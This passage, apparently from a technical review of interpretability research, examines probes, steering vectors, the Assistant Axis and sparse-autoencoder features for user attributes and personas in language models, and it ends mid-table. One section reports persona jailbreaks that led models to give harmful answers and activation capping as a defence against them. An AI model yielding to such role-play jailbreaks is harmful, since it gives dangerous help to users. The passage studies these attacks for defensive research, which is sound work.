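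The negative U for education means that the probe did slightly worse than the word classifier. It may have done so because the classifier has access to every word, while the probe has only one activation, which may have lost some of the clues. The gap is only about one percentage point, or about six to nine conversations in Garg's test sets of roughly 580 to 900. Garg advises comparing the raw accuracies when the headroom is this small.

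In conditional probing, the researcher trains one classifier on simple inputs and another on those inputs and the activations together, then measures how much the activations improve accuracy. This avoids penalising a probe for clues that its activations have lost. Garg tried this on a model of the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. A linear classifier given each player's disc placements, but not the later colour changes, predicted the colours on the board with 76.8% accuracy. With the activations added, accuracy was 76.7%. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", adding the activations raised accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9%. The same test on the user conversations would show whether activations add anything to the wording, although accuracy from the wording alone is already 92% to 98%, which leaves little room for improvement.

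Training on one source of conversations and testing on the other would leave more room for a probe to outperform a word classifier. Word classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's conversations were 76% to 90% accurate on Llama-2-Chat's, and Garg infers that part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the text. The results for age and socioeconomic status fit this inference, since classifiers trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations did 5 and 7 points better. For gender, they did only 1 point better (77% against 76%), so Llama-2-Chat's conversations may contain weaker cues to gender.

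Llama-2-Chat-13B may still have a model of its user. The conversations were meant to reveal the attributes, so a probe would score close to 100% whether the activations held an estimate of the user's age or only traces of particular words. Garg says that a proper test needs data where the wording does not cue the attribute. The data must still contain some evidence of the attribute, or the model would have nothing to infer it from. The best test conversations would give clues that require some understanding and that word counts from the training data do not capture.

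Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) came closer to this in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They criticised Chen and colleagues' data because the models that wrote it conveyed attributes mostly through stereotypes, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes on the tested model. They trained their own probes only on opening messages that either stated an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or gave no information. These probes reached 100% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the answer was in the text.

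The researchers then applied the probes to conversations in which the user never stated an attribute but mentioned stereotypical foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The probes' predictions shifted toward the stereotyped groups in all three models tested, especially for gender and race. A word classifier trained on the opening messages would have learned almost no relevant words, since phrases such as "clothing design" do not appear in them. This result is therefore better evidence than the earlier test that the models link such topics to an attribute of the user.

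### What steering adds

Steering leaves the conversation's text unchanged, so the wording cannot explain why Chen and colleagues' chatbot stopped offering direct flights. The control probes also worked better for steering, even though all four scored below the wording floor, with U between −0.09 and −1.17. A probe with a poor normalised score may therefore still have found a direction that the model responds to.

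The direction may have changed the model's estimate of the user, or it may have made words about saving money more likely regardless of who the user was. To tell these apart, one could steer the model and then ask it questions whose answers depend on the user's status but share little vocabulary with the training conversations.

A success rate for steering also needs a baseline. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered two responses in opposite directions and had a judge model choose between them. As a control, the judge also compared two unsteered responses, where the expected accuracy is 50%. The judge's accuracy rose with steering strength for 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept, which is harder to explain by chance than a single success rate.

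Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, show why a random direction is also a useful comparison. They asked Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about its user and counted how often steering changed the answer to the intended one. Steering with a difference of means in the ordinary activations succeeded 21% of the time, and steering with a random direction of the same length succeeded 13% of the time. More than half of the apparent effect could therefore have come from disturbing the model in any direction.

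The researchers then learned a 128-number summary of each conversation, trained so that a second copy of the model, given the summary but not the conversation, would give the same answers about the user. Steering along differences of means in these summaries succeeded 78% of the time. It also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so the directions were far from specific to one attribute.

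Other experiments show more directly that a model may not use information a probe can decode. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studies a task with about 50 possible answers. When the model answered incorrectly, a linear probe on its final layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of outputs. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The features the model used could not be identified from the probe's weights alone.

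Comparing the accuracies of two probes also does not show which property shapes a model's representations more, because accuracy measures only how easy each property is to read. In *Beyond Decodability*, probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, which shows only that the speaker's identity was easier to read.

### Probes on conversations between people and chatbots

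In June 2026, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested user-attribute probes on real user conversations. One dataset, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. The other, the Community Alignment Dataset, has 26,521 English conversations from 1,220 participants in India and the United States. The participants reported their own attributes. The researchers trained linear probes on the last-token activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

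The study reports macro F1, the average across groups of a score that combines how many of a group's members the probe finds with how often it is right when it predicts that group. The best scores were around 0.4 with all groups included and around 0.7 for pairs of equally sized groups, where guessing would score about 0.5. Many of these pairs were far apart, such as users aged 18 to 24 and those over 55. In some later layers, the probes beat both random guessing and always choosing the largest group, except for Gemma's probe for education on PRISM.

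These figures are much lower than the 0.94 to 0.98 for Llama-2-Chat-13B, but the two studies differ in models, labels and metrics as well as data. The newer study has no wording floor, and a probe could beat that study's baselines by detecting topics. For example, younger participants in PRISM were more likely to discuss job searches. Even these modest scores may therefore come from the text.

Probes may also have little headroom in the human conversations from PRISM, because the ceiling may be low, whereas in the role-played conversations the floor was high. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, to infer seven attributes from the PRISM conversations. It did better than always choosing the largest group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. If a typical conversation reveals little about its author, a probe with a low score may still have recovered most of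 what was there. Kimi's results are only a rough guide to the ceiling, because it chose the largest groups too often and a better predictor might have done more with the same text.

The study's behavioural results suggest that, in these conversations, the models made little use of any estimate they had. The researchers added questions about what salary to ask for and compared the recommendations across groups. Where the differences were statistically significant, the two most distinct groups received recommendations that differed by $342 on average. Recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, and the topic of the conversation was the best predictor.

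Labels that record the user's true attributes can also make a probe look less accurate than it is. If a 60-year-old writes in a way that makes the model take them for a teenager, a probe that reads the model's belief perfectly will output "teenager", and the researcher will count this as an error. Holmov and colleagues therefore used the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user as labels. They found that probes trained on explicit statements of an attribute, in the style of Neplenbroek and colleagues, scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the model's beliefs in natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same kind of conversation.

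This suggests that stated and inferred attributes are represented differently in the activations, so a probe for the first may miss much of the second. Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with ones fitted to random vectors, which contain no information about the conversation, so the result does not show that the better probes detect more than the wording. A word classifier might also predict the model's beliefs quite well.

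### A checklist for published role probes

1. Find out what the label records. It may be a tag, the attribute assigned to a role-player, a fact about a real user, or the model's own answer about the user. Only the last of these directly concerns what the model believes.
2. Look for a classifier that used the text alone, with the same training and test data as the probe. Random guessing and the largest group are much weaker comparisons. If there is no such classifier but the conversations are public, anyone can train one without running the language model.
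3. Compare the headroom with the uncertainty in the floor. When the floor is above about 0.9, the raw scores are usually more informative than U.
4. If the score is low, check whether a careful reader or a stronger model can predict the label from the same text.
5. Check how the test text differs from the training text. A different author or generating model is a harder test than a random split, and all of one person's conversations should be on the same side of the split.
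6. For a probe with hidden layers, look for a control task. For any probe, check whether the roles differ in position or length.
7. Before accepting that the model uses the concept, look for steering or ablation with a random direction of equal size as a comparison, and for effects on other attributes. Features learned without labels can provide a further test.

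## How the list of roles limits what a probe can find

A supervised probe can output only the labels it was trained on, so one objection to supervised probing is that it imposes the researcher's categories on the model. The list of labels can omit a role that the model represents, merge two roles that it represents separately, or split something that it represents as a unit. A probe can therefore give a misleading picture of the model's roles even if it detects the model's internal representations rather than the wording of the text.

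### Roles outside the list

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell whether a model is speaking as a teacher or a judge. Teacher activations average (2, 0), judge activations average (−2, 0), and training gives w = (1, 0) with an offset of zero. The averages then score 2 and −2, which are probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 that the speaker is a teacher. The model now speaks as a ghost, which was not in the training data, and its activation is (0, 3):

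s = 1·0 + 0·3 = 0

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and so does an activation of (0, 0), from text with no sign of either role. The researcher would see uncertainty between teacher and judge in both cases, because the probe gives no weight to the entry in which the ghost stands out. If the ghost's activation had been (2, 3), the probe would have classified it as a teacher with 88% confidence.

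Adding more classes does not solve the problem. Suppose a softmax probe with five classes produces the scores (2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The probability of the first class is

p(1) = e² / (e² + 4) ≈ 7.39 / 11.39 ≈ 0.65

A softmax probe treats every text as belonging to one of its listed roles, which is known as the closed-set problem. If a probe for five roles produces the scores (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), it assigns 65% to the first role even if the text belongs to a sixth. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so (−8, −10, −10, −10, −10) would also give 65%, although every score is strongly negative. If the researcher had included the sixth role and it had scored 4, the first role would have received 11% and the sixth 83%.

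Separate yes-or-no probes, like those Chen and colleagues trained for user attributes, can all return low probabilities at once. Five scores of −3 would give about 5% each, which suggests that no role on the list fits. This works only if the unlisted role falls on the "no" side of every probe. The teacher probe, for example, would still give the ghost at (0, 3) a probability of 50%.

The researcher could also measure how far an activation lies from the training averages. The ghost is 3.6 units from both teacher and judge, while the point (0, 0) is 2 units from each. A large distance is a reason to look more closely, but an unusual topic or language could also produce one.

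### Merged and split roles

A probe can be perfectly accurate even when its label merges two different roles. Suppose a researcher labels two characters "mystic", an oracle at (2, 2) and a hermit at (2, −2), and contrasts them with ordinary responses at (0, 0). The difference of means is (2, 0). This direction separates mystics from ordinary responses perfectly, but it gives the oracle and the hermit the same reading because their second coordinates, the only ones that differ, average to zero.

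Persona vectors carry this risk because each one starts from the name of a single trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025. According to *Where is the Mind?*, they built vectors for seven traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, in two small open models by contrasting prompts that encouraged a trait with prompts that suppressed it.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) explains in detail how to build a vector for one trait, altruism. The researchers first described altruistic responses as ones that benefit other people, "often at a cost or risk to the speaker", without expecting anything in return. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 50 moral dilemmas. Each was paired with five altruistic and five non-altruistic instructions, making 500 prompts. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt, so the description of altruism shapes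 it before anyone collects activations. The vector also needs a steering test, because two averages are rarely identical and the same calculation would produce a vector for almost any trait name.

There is some evidence that a single label may cover several things that the model represents separately. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that different ways of eliciting the same persona emphasised distinct facets of it. However, these differences may instead reflect traces of the eliciting prompts in the vectors.

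Other evidence points towards splitting. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) studied eight persona vectors in models' reasoning and calculated their effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a set of vectors spans. For eight vectors, it ranges from 1 if they are all parallel to 8 if they are perpendicular and equal in length. The study found values from 1.85 to 3.74, so the eight names correspond to far fewer than eight independent directions. This doesn't establish that the model treats any two of the personas as one. For example, the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) are almost parallel because they share a large first component, but their second components still distinguish them.

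In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied 14 personas, such as a utilitarian and a political conservative. For each persona, they used 300 statements that fitted it and 300 that did not, all written by a language model. They compared the activations at each statement's last token, layer by layer, in three 32-layer models. The two groups were furthest apart in the final third of the layers. But in Llama 3 8B, the statements about personality traits already formed partly separate clusters in the second layer, so differences in wording probably explain some of the separation.

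The researchers then tried to pick out one persona's statements from those of other personas on the same topic. For nine of the 14 personas, precision was only 0.42 to 0.63, so roughly half of the selected statements belonged to a different persona. When the alternatives were statements that did not fit the persona, precision was at least 0.77 for all 14. The labels may be finer than the distinctions the model makes, or the statements themselves may be ambiguous, since a believer in moral duties and a believer in virtue might both condemn lying.

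Cintas and colleagues also found that all five ethical personas shared 17.6% of the entries in the activation vector that best identified them, while the four political personas shared 9.4%. They conclude that political views have more distinct locations in the model. This is weaker evidence about merging and splitting, because individual entries may not mean anything and two personas can share entries but have different directions.

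### Finding axes among 275 characters

Lu and colleagues relied less on any one label by listing 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to oracle and hive, and calculating the main differences among them. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

For each role, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts, and the researchers combined these with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. The questions invite different answers from different characters; one asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work. GPT-4.1 mini then classified each response as fully in role, partly in role but still identifying as an AI, or not in role.

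The researchers discarded the responses in the last group, then averaged the activations within each of the other two groups that had at least ten responses. The role "robot" could therefore yield one vector for a robot and another for an AI with robotic traits. This produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model, all from the middle layer.

They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It first subtracts the mean vector v̄ from every role vector v_i. The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction u of length one that maximises

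(1/n) Σ_i [(v_i − v̄)·u]²

The second component maximises the same quantity among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The calculation does not use the names of the roles.

The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, such as "calm" and "dramatic", using prompts that encouraged or discouraged each trait. The table shows how many components are needed to explain 70% of the variance.

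| Model | Role vectors | Components for roles | Components for traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

These are small numbers for vectors with thousands of entries, but they describe only the variation among the chosen roles. The components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in the models' ordinary responses to 18,777 chat prompts. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly reflects the responses' topics and sentence structure, but it could also include role concepts missing from the list.

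In all three models, PC1 had characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans towards one end and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant towards the other. The default Assistant, which was not among the role vectors, was almost at the second end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles on each component, it was 0.03 from that end of PC1 and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine components. For traits, PC1 ran roughly from conscientious and calm to impulsive and flippant.

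Later components differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 separated collective beings such as swarms from individuals such as teenagers, but in Gemma it separated informal roles from systematic ones. The researchers named the components by inspecting the roles at each end, and put question marks after the names they gave PC3.

### Why the researchers recommend a contrast vector

Since PC1 seemed to measure resemblance to the Assistant, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the difference of means described earlier, using only the fully played roles. They recommend this contrast vector over PC1 because PCA finds the largest difference among the roles, which need not be resemblance to the Assistant. In a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the default Assistant did not lie at one end of PC1.

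In the three main models, the two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). Danilov and colleagues later used the same kind of difference of means to measure whether SAE features move a model towards the Assistant or other personas.

The method therefore combines supervised and unsupervised steps. Researchers and a language model chose the roles, PCA found axes among them without using the roles' names, and people interpreted the result. For the final axis, the researchers used a label again, "default Assistant".

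As expected, when Lu and colleagues steered activations along the axis away from the Assistant, the models more often claimed to be the character in the prompt. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and developer, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

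They also tested jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that told the models to play harmful characters. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Steering the models towards the Assistant reduced the rate significantly, usually because they redirected their answers to something harmless instead of refusing.

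Constant steering changes every response, including ones that are already typical of the Assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the axis, scaled to length one. If the threshold is 3 and the projection is 1, the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 3. A projection above 3 stays the same. The best settings applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping along PC1 was less effective.

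These results show that the axis affects behaviour, but different roles can have similar positions on it. In another experiment, the researchers asked Qwen to play a character and then asked it a harmful question. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave harmful answers more often as the demon. Across characters and models, position on the axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Distance from the Assistant indicates that the model has taken on some other character, but identifying that character requires a second measurement.

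### How the sample of roles affects the axes

PCA gives every vector on the list equal weight, so the choice of roles can change the components even if the model stays the same. Suppose a list has four roles:

- consultant: (3, 0)
- ghost: (−3, 0)
- swarm: (0, 2)
- teenager: (0, −2)

Their mean is (0, 0). The squared values add up to 18 for the first entry and 8 for the second, so PC1 points along the first entry and accounts for 18/26, or 69%, of the variance. A researcher might call PC1 "Assistant-like to fantastical".

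The researcher adds "hive" and "colony", which have the same vector as "swarm", and "adolescent" and "schoolchild", which have the same vector as "teenager". The total for the first entry is still 18, but the total for the second rises to 24, so PC1 turns by 90 degrees and its natural name becomes "collective to individual". With less tidy numbers, near-duplicates would usually turn PC1 by less than 90 degrees.

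A contrast vector is more stable here. If the default Assistant is at (4, 0), subtracting the mean of the roles gives (4, 0) for both lists. The vector can still shift if the added roles move the mean to one side. For example, adding "hive" and "colony" without the two young people would move the mean to (0, 0.67) and turn the contrast vector by about 9 degrees.

The real list may have had a similar influence on PC1. Lu and colleagues found that roles fell in nearly the same order on PC1 in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. This is good evidence that PC1 is not specific to one model. However, all three models played the same 275 roles, so the agreement cannot rule out an effect of the list. The analysis also included separate vectors for fully and partly played roles. In a partly played role, by definition, the model still calls itself an AI, so including both kinds may have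 strengthened a component that measures resemblance to the Assistant.

Studies with other lists have found other leading components. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), PC1 separates refusal personas from frustration personas, PC2 separates Chinese from Indian culture, and PC3 separates writing with emoji from writing in capitals. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analysed 385 pairs of traits. Its PC1 explains 37% of the variance and concerns intellect and competence, while its PC2 explains 22% and concerns warmth. A 1968 study found similar intellectual and social axes in people's judgements of trait words. The two 2026 studies also differ from the work of Lu and colleagues in ways other than their lists, so they do not isolate the effect of the list. However, they give little reason to treat any one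 PC1 as the main axis of a model's personas in general.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tested more directly how much the contrast vector depends on the sample. They rebuilt the Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B from 30 roles and 50 questions, drawn at random from the original lists. The rebuilt axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. Two independent runs of the smaller version had a similarity of 0.969 with each other, so dropping most of the roles changed the axis hardly more than repeating the experiment did. An independently written list would be a harder test, because the smaller sample came from the same 275 roles.

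The original prompts were all in English, so the list also omitted variation across languages. Yoo and colleagues used a language model to translate the prompts into 30 other languages and built an axis in each. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains only part of the gap, since two Swahili runs agreed at 0.886. Poor translations could also explain some of it, because no human checked them.

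When activation capping was calibrated on English, the default Assistant's average projection lay above the cap only in English. In the other 30 languages, the cap would alter the model's activations even during normal behavior. Calling the English direction "the" Assistant Axis therefore groups together states that differ between languages. The choice of axis had a smaller effect on steering. In nine languages, steering away from the Assistant along each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis.

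### The case for labels

A researcher who names a role in advance can also say what result would count against the hypothesis. If PC1 measures resemblance to the Assistant, the default Assistant should lie near one end of it. It did in three of Lu and colleagues' models but not in Llama 3.1 70B, so the hypothesis failed for that model and the researchers changed their recommended method. If someone names a component only after seeing which roles lie at its ends, the name is harder to prove wrong.

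Labels also let researchers look for the same concept in different models or at different stages of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found vectors for its four traits within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model. These early vectors remained largely effective for steering the finished chat model. Without a fixed definition of each trait, it would be hard to say that the early and late vectors represented the same trait.

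In *PERSONA* (2026), trait vectors for Llama 3 8B still worked when different language models, including small open ones, wrote the contrasting prompts. This is evidence that such vectors capture more than one prompt writer's habits. It does not address traits the list omits, because changing the writer does not add traits to the list.

Longer and more varied lists reduce omissions. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses about 2,000 personas, each a short description such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony", and tries to include uncommon types as well as common ones. But the 40 questions it asks each persona come from personality questionnaires for people, so the responses may vary mainly in ways that human psychology already describes. The forum post *Persona Cartography Charting Language Model Personality* suggests that models might have strange personas that frameworks from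 human psychology cannot predict, and proposes an unsupervised search for traits that nobody defined beforehand.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete, but they argue that they have captured important dimensions because a few components explain most of the variation. However, an unlisted role cannot add a dimension to the analysis, so low dimensionality among 275 roles is limited evidence about other roles. One could test the argument by calculating the components from half of the roles and measuring how much of the variation among the other half they explain. If they explained certain roles poorly, that would suggest the first half was missing a dimension. The test would still miss any role that nobody had thought to prompt for.

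## Searching a sparse autoencoder for role features

Researchers can use a learned dictionary to look for roles that nobody has thought to list, by recording which features are active in different situations and then working out what those features do. Danilov and colleagues searched for personas this way. They chose a dictionary, its layers and the tokens to examine, recorded activations in several settings, and filtered the features. They then steered the model with those that remained, and interpreted and named the effects.

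Some dictionary searches are much less open. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) starts with texts that do or do not express a chosen personality trait, uses an SAE to break down the average difference between their activations, and ranks the features by their contribution to that difference. This method can find only features related to the chosen traits, so it has the same main limitation as a probe. Danilov and colleagues instead compared broad situations and kept features that were common in some but not equally common in all, regardless of what those features did.

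### Choosing the dictionary, layers and tokens

Danilov and colleagues studied Gemma-3-4B-IT with dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released for its Gemma 3 models. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million features and differ in how many features are active on each token. Google's download page for this model's dictionaries, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features and the "medium" setting, in which about 30 to 60 features are active on each token. The researchers used the medium dictionaries with about 65,000 features.

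This choice limited the researchers to layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, the only four of the model's 34 layers with dictionaries of that size. They left out layer 29 because steering there had little effect on the output in early trials.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the dictionaries first on text of the kind used in pretraining and then on chats in which Gemma had answered prompts from two public datasets. The chats should help with roles that seldom appear elsewhere. But the training also penalised features that were active on many tokens, and an aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. This could make some role concepts harder to find. For example, a feature for "the Assistant is speaking" might be active throughout the model's replies, which make up much of the chat data.

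Danilov and colleagues chose tokens where they expected information about the speaker to collect. Five are at the boundary between turns and are the same in every sample: a marker that ends the user's turn, a newline, a marker that starts the next turn, the word "model" and another newline. The others are "you" in the user's message and "I" in the reply.

Research on another model supports using the last token before the reply. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The readings at that token predicted the readings during the reply. They also changed when the researchers altered only a number in the prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller the user had taken, so they reflected more than emotional words.

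In the same study, the emotion directions followed whichever emotion was relevant at the current token and did not by themselves track any one character's emotional state. Similarly, a feature that is active just before a reply may represent what the model is about to write rather than a lasting property of the speaker.

### Recording activations in three settings

In the Assistant setting, the model had no system prompt. The researchers took 100 everyday requests and remarks and rewrote each one to express each of 25 emotions, once towards the model, once about the user and once about somebody else, which gave 7,500 samples. They chose emotional messages because they expected these to bring out differences between speakers.

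The Roleplay setting used the same design with a system prompt such as "You are a dog named Poppy." The other three personas were Jamy the janitor, Jane the English teacher and the factory robot, and the four together gave 30,000 samples. In the Story setting, the user asked for a story that mentioned one of 200 everyday concepts and had a character who expressed one of the 25 emotions. This added 5,000 samples, for a total of 42,500. The model wrote a 50-token response to each.

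The Assistant and Roleplay settings form a fairly good contrast set. When the emotion concerned the user or somebody else, the user's message was identical in both settings and only the system prompt differed. The Story samples differed in more ways. The user asked for a piece of writing and expressed no emotion, so the model had nobody to comfort or congratulate.

For every feature and token position, the researchers calculated the average activation and the density (the percentage of samples in which the feature is active). They did this separately for six groups: the Assistant, each of the four personas, and Story.

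### Three filters

Tens of thousands of features were active at the chosen tokens, and the researchers kept fewer than 1% of them.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active at the chosen tokens | 11,755 | 31,357 | 26,364 |
| Features kept | 108 | 225 | 196 |

The first filter removed features that were active at fewer than 40% of the boundary tokens. The researchers chose this threshold because an SAE often splits one concept among several features. They assumed an average of 2.5 features per concept, each covering an equal share of the samples, so each feature would be active in 1/2.5 = 40% of them. They had no measurement of splitting for this SAE and based the 2.5 on other SAEs.

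They used a higher threshold for pronouns, which can occur several times in a sample. If a feature has a 40% chance of being active on each of two pronouns, it has a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of being active on at least one. They rounded this down to 60%.

The second filter removes features that are about equally common in all six groups. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly a quantity is spread:

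q_i = density in group i / sum of the six densities

H = −Σ q_i log q_i / log 6

The entropy H is 0 when a feature is active in only one group and 1 when it is equally common in all of them. The researchers discarded features with H above 0.95.

The third filter tests whether a feature depends on the exact wording of the instructions. For personas, the researchers replaced "You are" with "You're" or "Respond as". For stories, one variation used a different request and another replaced the request with the opening of a story for the model to continue. A feature at the boundary tokens had to remain active in at least 40% of the samples under each variation. The researchers also kept story features that passed with the new request but not with the continuation, and analysed them separately as "onset-only" features. These made up 60% of the features found only in Story, so much of what distinguishes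 that setting concerns starting a story rather than being a character in one.

### How the filters can discard a role

A role can fail the first filter because it is rare. Each emotion accounts for only 4% of the samples in a group, so if the model adopted a role whenever, and only when, the user was stressed, its feature would have a density of 4%, far below the threshold. A common role could also fail if the dictionary had split it into more features than expected. Four features that divided the samples equally would each have a density of 25%, and the filter would remove all four.

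The paper describes the threshold as a share of the whole dataset, but the results suggest that a feature could pass by reaching it in any one of the six groups. For example, feature 17452 at layer 9 passed although it was active only in Story samples, which make up 12% of the dataset. The division into groups therefore affects which roles are common enough to keep. If the researchers had grouped Poppy with many other characters, a feature active only for her would probably have failed.

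The entropy filter has the opposite problem, because it removes role concepts that all the settings share. The model replies to a user in every setting, so a feature that represented the presence of an addressee, like the addressivity that Sun and colleagues studied, could be active in every sample. Its entropy would be 1, and the filter would remove it. The filter also doesn't account for activation strength, so it would remove a feature that was active in every sample even if the activation was 30 times as strong for the robot as for anyone else.

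Feature 143 at layer 17 makes the model comfort the user and acknowledge their emotions, which is one of the best-known behaviors of an assistant. It passed the entropy filter only because the dataset included stories. Its density is at least 99.5% for the Assistant and all four personas, and 0% for Story. Five nearly equal densities and a zero give an entropy of about log 5 / log 6 ≈ 0.90, which is below the cutoff. Without the Story setting, the entropy would have been about 1, and the filter would have removed the feature.

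A small difference in density can decide whether a feature appears in the results. Feature 2575 at layer 9, which makes characters describe themselves as an AI, has densities from 47% to 99% among the Assistant and personas and 21.1% in Story, giving an entropy of about 0.949. If its density in Story had been 25%, the entropy would have been about 0.956 and the feature would have been excluded.

### Steering and judging the effects

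Densities show when a feature is active but not what it does, so Danilov and colleagues steered the model with each feature. They wrote 12 new prompts: four questions about the Assistant's identity, four that assigned a persona (such as Lyra, an elven archivist), and four requests for stories. For each prompt, they steered in both directions and generated three responses per direction, one with the most likely token at every step and two with random sampling. This gave 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 steered responses per feature, which they compared with 36 unsteered ones.

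They decided against ablation because it often seemed to miss a feature's effect. In a preliminary check, removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was connected to. Other features, or the same information at other tokens, could take its place. Steering avoids this problem, but it can push activations outside their normal range.

A language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, then compared the responses, described the main effect of steering in each direction, and listed the responses that showed it. The 72 responses form six groups of 12, one for each combination of setting and direction. The researchers kept a feature only if, in at least two groups, at least 10 of the 12 responses showed the effect. This final filter reduced the list to the numbers above.

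The judge's instructions included the strong assumption that each feature does one coherent thing. The researchers added it after finding that the judge otherwise invented a separate effect for each group. The assumption probably reduced false findings, but it also made it harder to discover a feature whose effect depends on who is speaking. Such a feature could matter for roles because it might, for example, make a teacher more formal and a dog more excitable.

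To check the judge, a human annotator examined 191 responses from 25 features without seeing the judge's verdict on each response. When the judge reported an effect, the annotator agreed 90% of the time, and the judge found 98% of the effects that the annotator saw. A second annotator agreed with the first on 93% of the responses. The annotators could read the judge's description of the effect, so the check shows that the judge could recognise the effects it had described, but not that people would have described them the same way.

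As a comparison, the researchers also steered with 50 random directions at each layer, and 72%, 60% and 40% passed the consistency test at layers 9, 17 and 22. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a feature is meaningful. The kind of effect is more informative, since 69% to 85% of the random directions that passed had no clear effect across most of the groups, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected features. Steering with features that the filters had rejected would be a stricter control, because these also come from the dictionary and may have coherent effects.

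### Four classes of feature

The researchers examined the judge's output for each remaining feature and labeled the feature. Most of the effects they could interpret fell into four classes, and the number of features in each class changed with depth.

| Class | Effect of steering | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | More vivid and literary writing | 27 | 35 | 30 |
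| Tone | A different manner, such as formal or childlike | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept | Words and objects from one subject, such as machinery | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | Traits, identity or commentary typical of the Assistant | 8 | 5 | 2 |

A Concept feature can affect any speaker. When the researchers steered with a feature for body parts, Gemma described itself as part of a torso and Lyra became an archivist of the "Upper Torse". Tone and Concept features account for much of the difference between the personas. At layer 17, for example, Poppy's features include "dog", "young child" and "childlike", while Jane's include "teacher" and "friendly".

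The Assistant-inducing features have three effects. Some give a persona one of the Assistant's habits, such as asking whether the user has any questions. Others make a persona describe itself as an AI, or even as Gemma. Four features at layer 9 bring in the Assistant to comment on the character or story instead of producing it. With one of these features, the model began analysing Lyra's personality instead of speaking as her.

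The commentator features also show that activation statistics alone are not enough to name a feature. Feature 17452 is active in every Story sample and in no Assistant or persona sample, so a researcher who saw only the densities might call it a story feature. But steering with it makes the model describe how it would write a story or play a character. In longer conversations, three of the four features could bring the Assistant back after a persona had spoken, but only if the steering covered part of a later user message. *The Assistant in Disguise*, the researchers' summary of the work, suggests that the features may concern the current task, and that the Assistant returns when a change of task interrupts the persona.

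### What the personas share with the Assistant

The personas kept many of the Assistant's features. The table gives the densities of some features whose steering effects are typical of the Assistant.

| Feature | Effect | Assistant | Four personas | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
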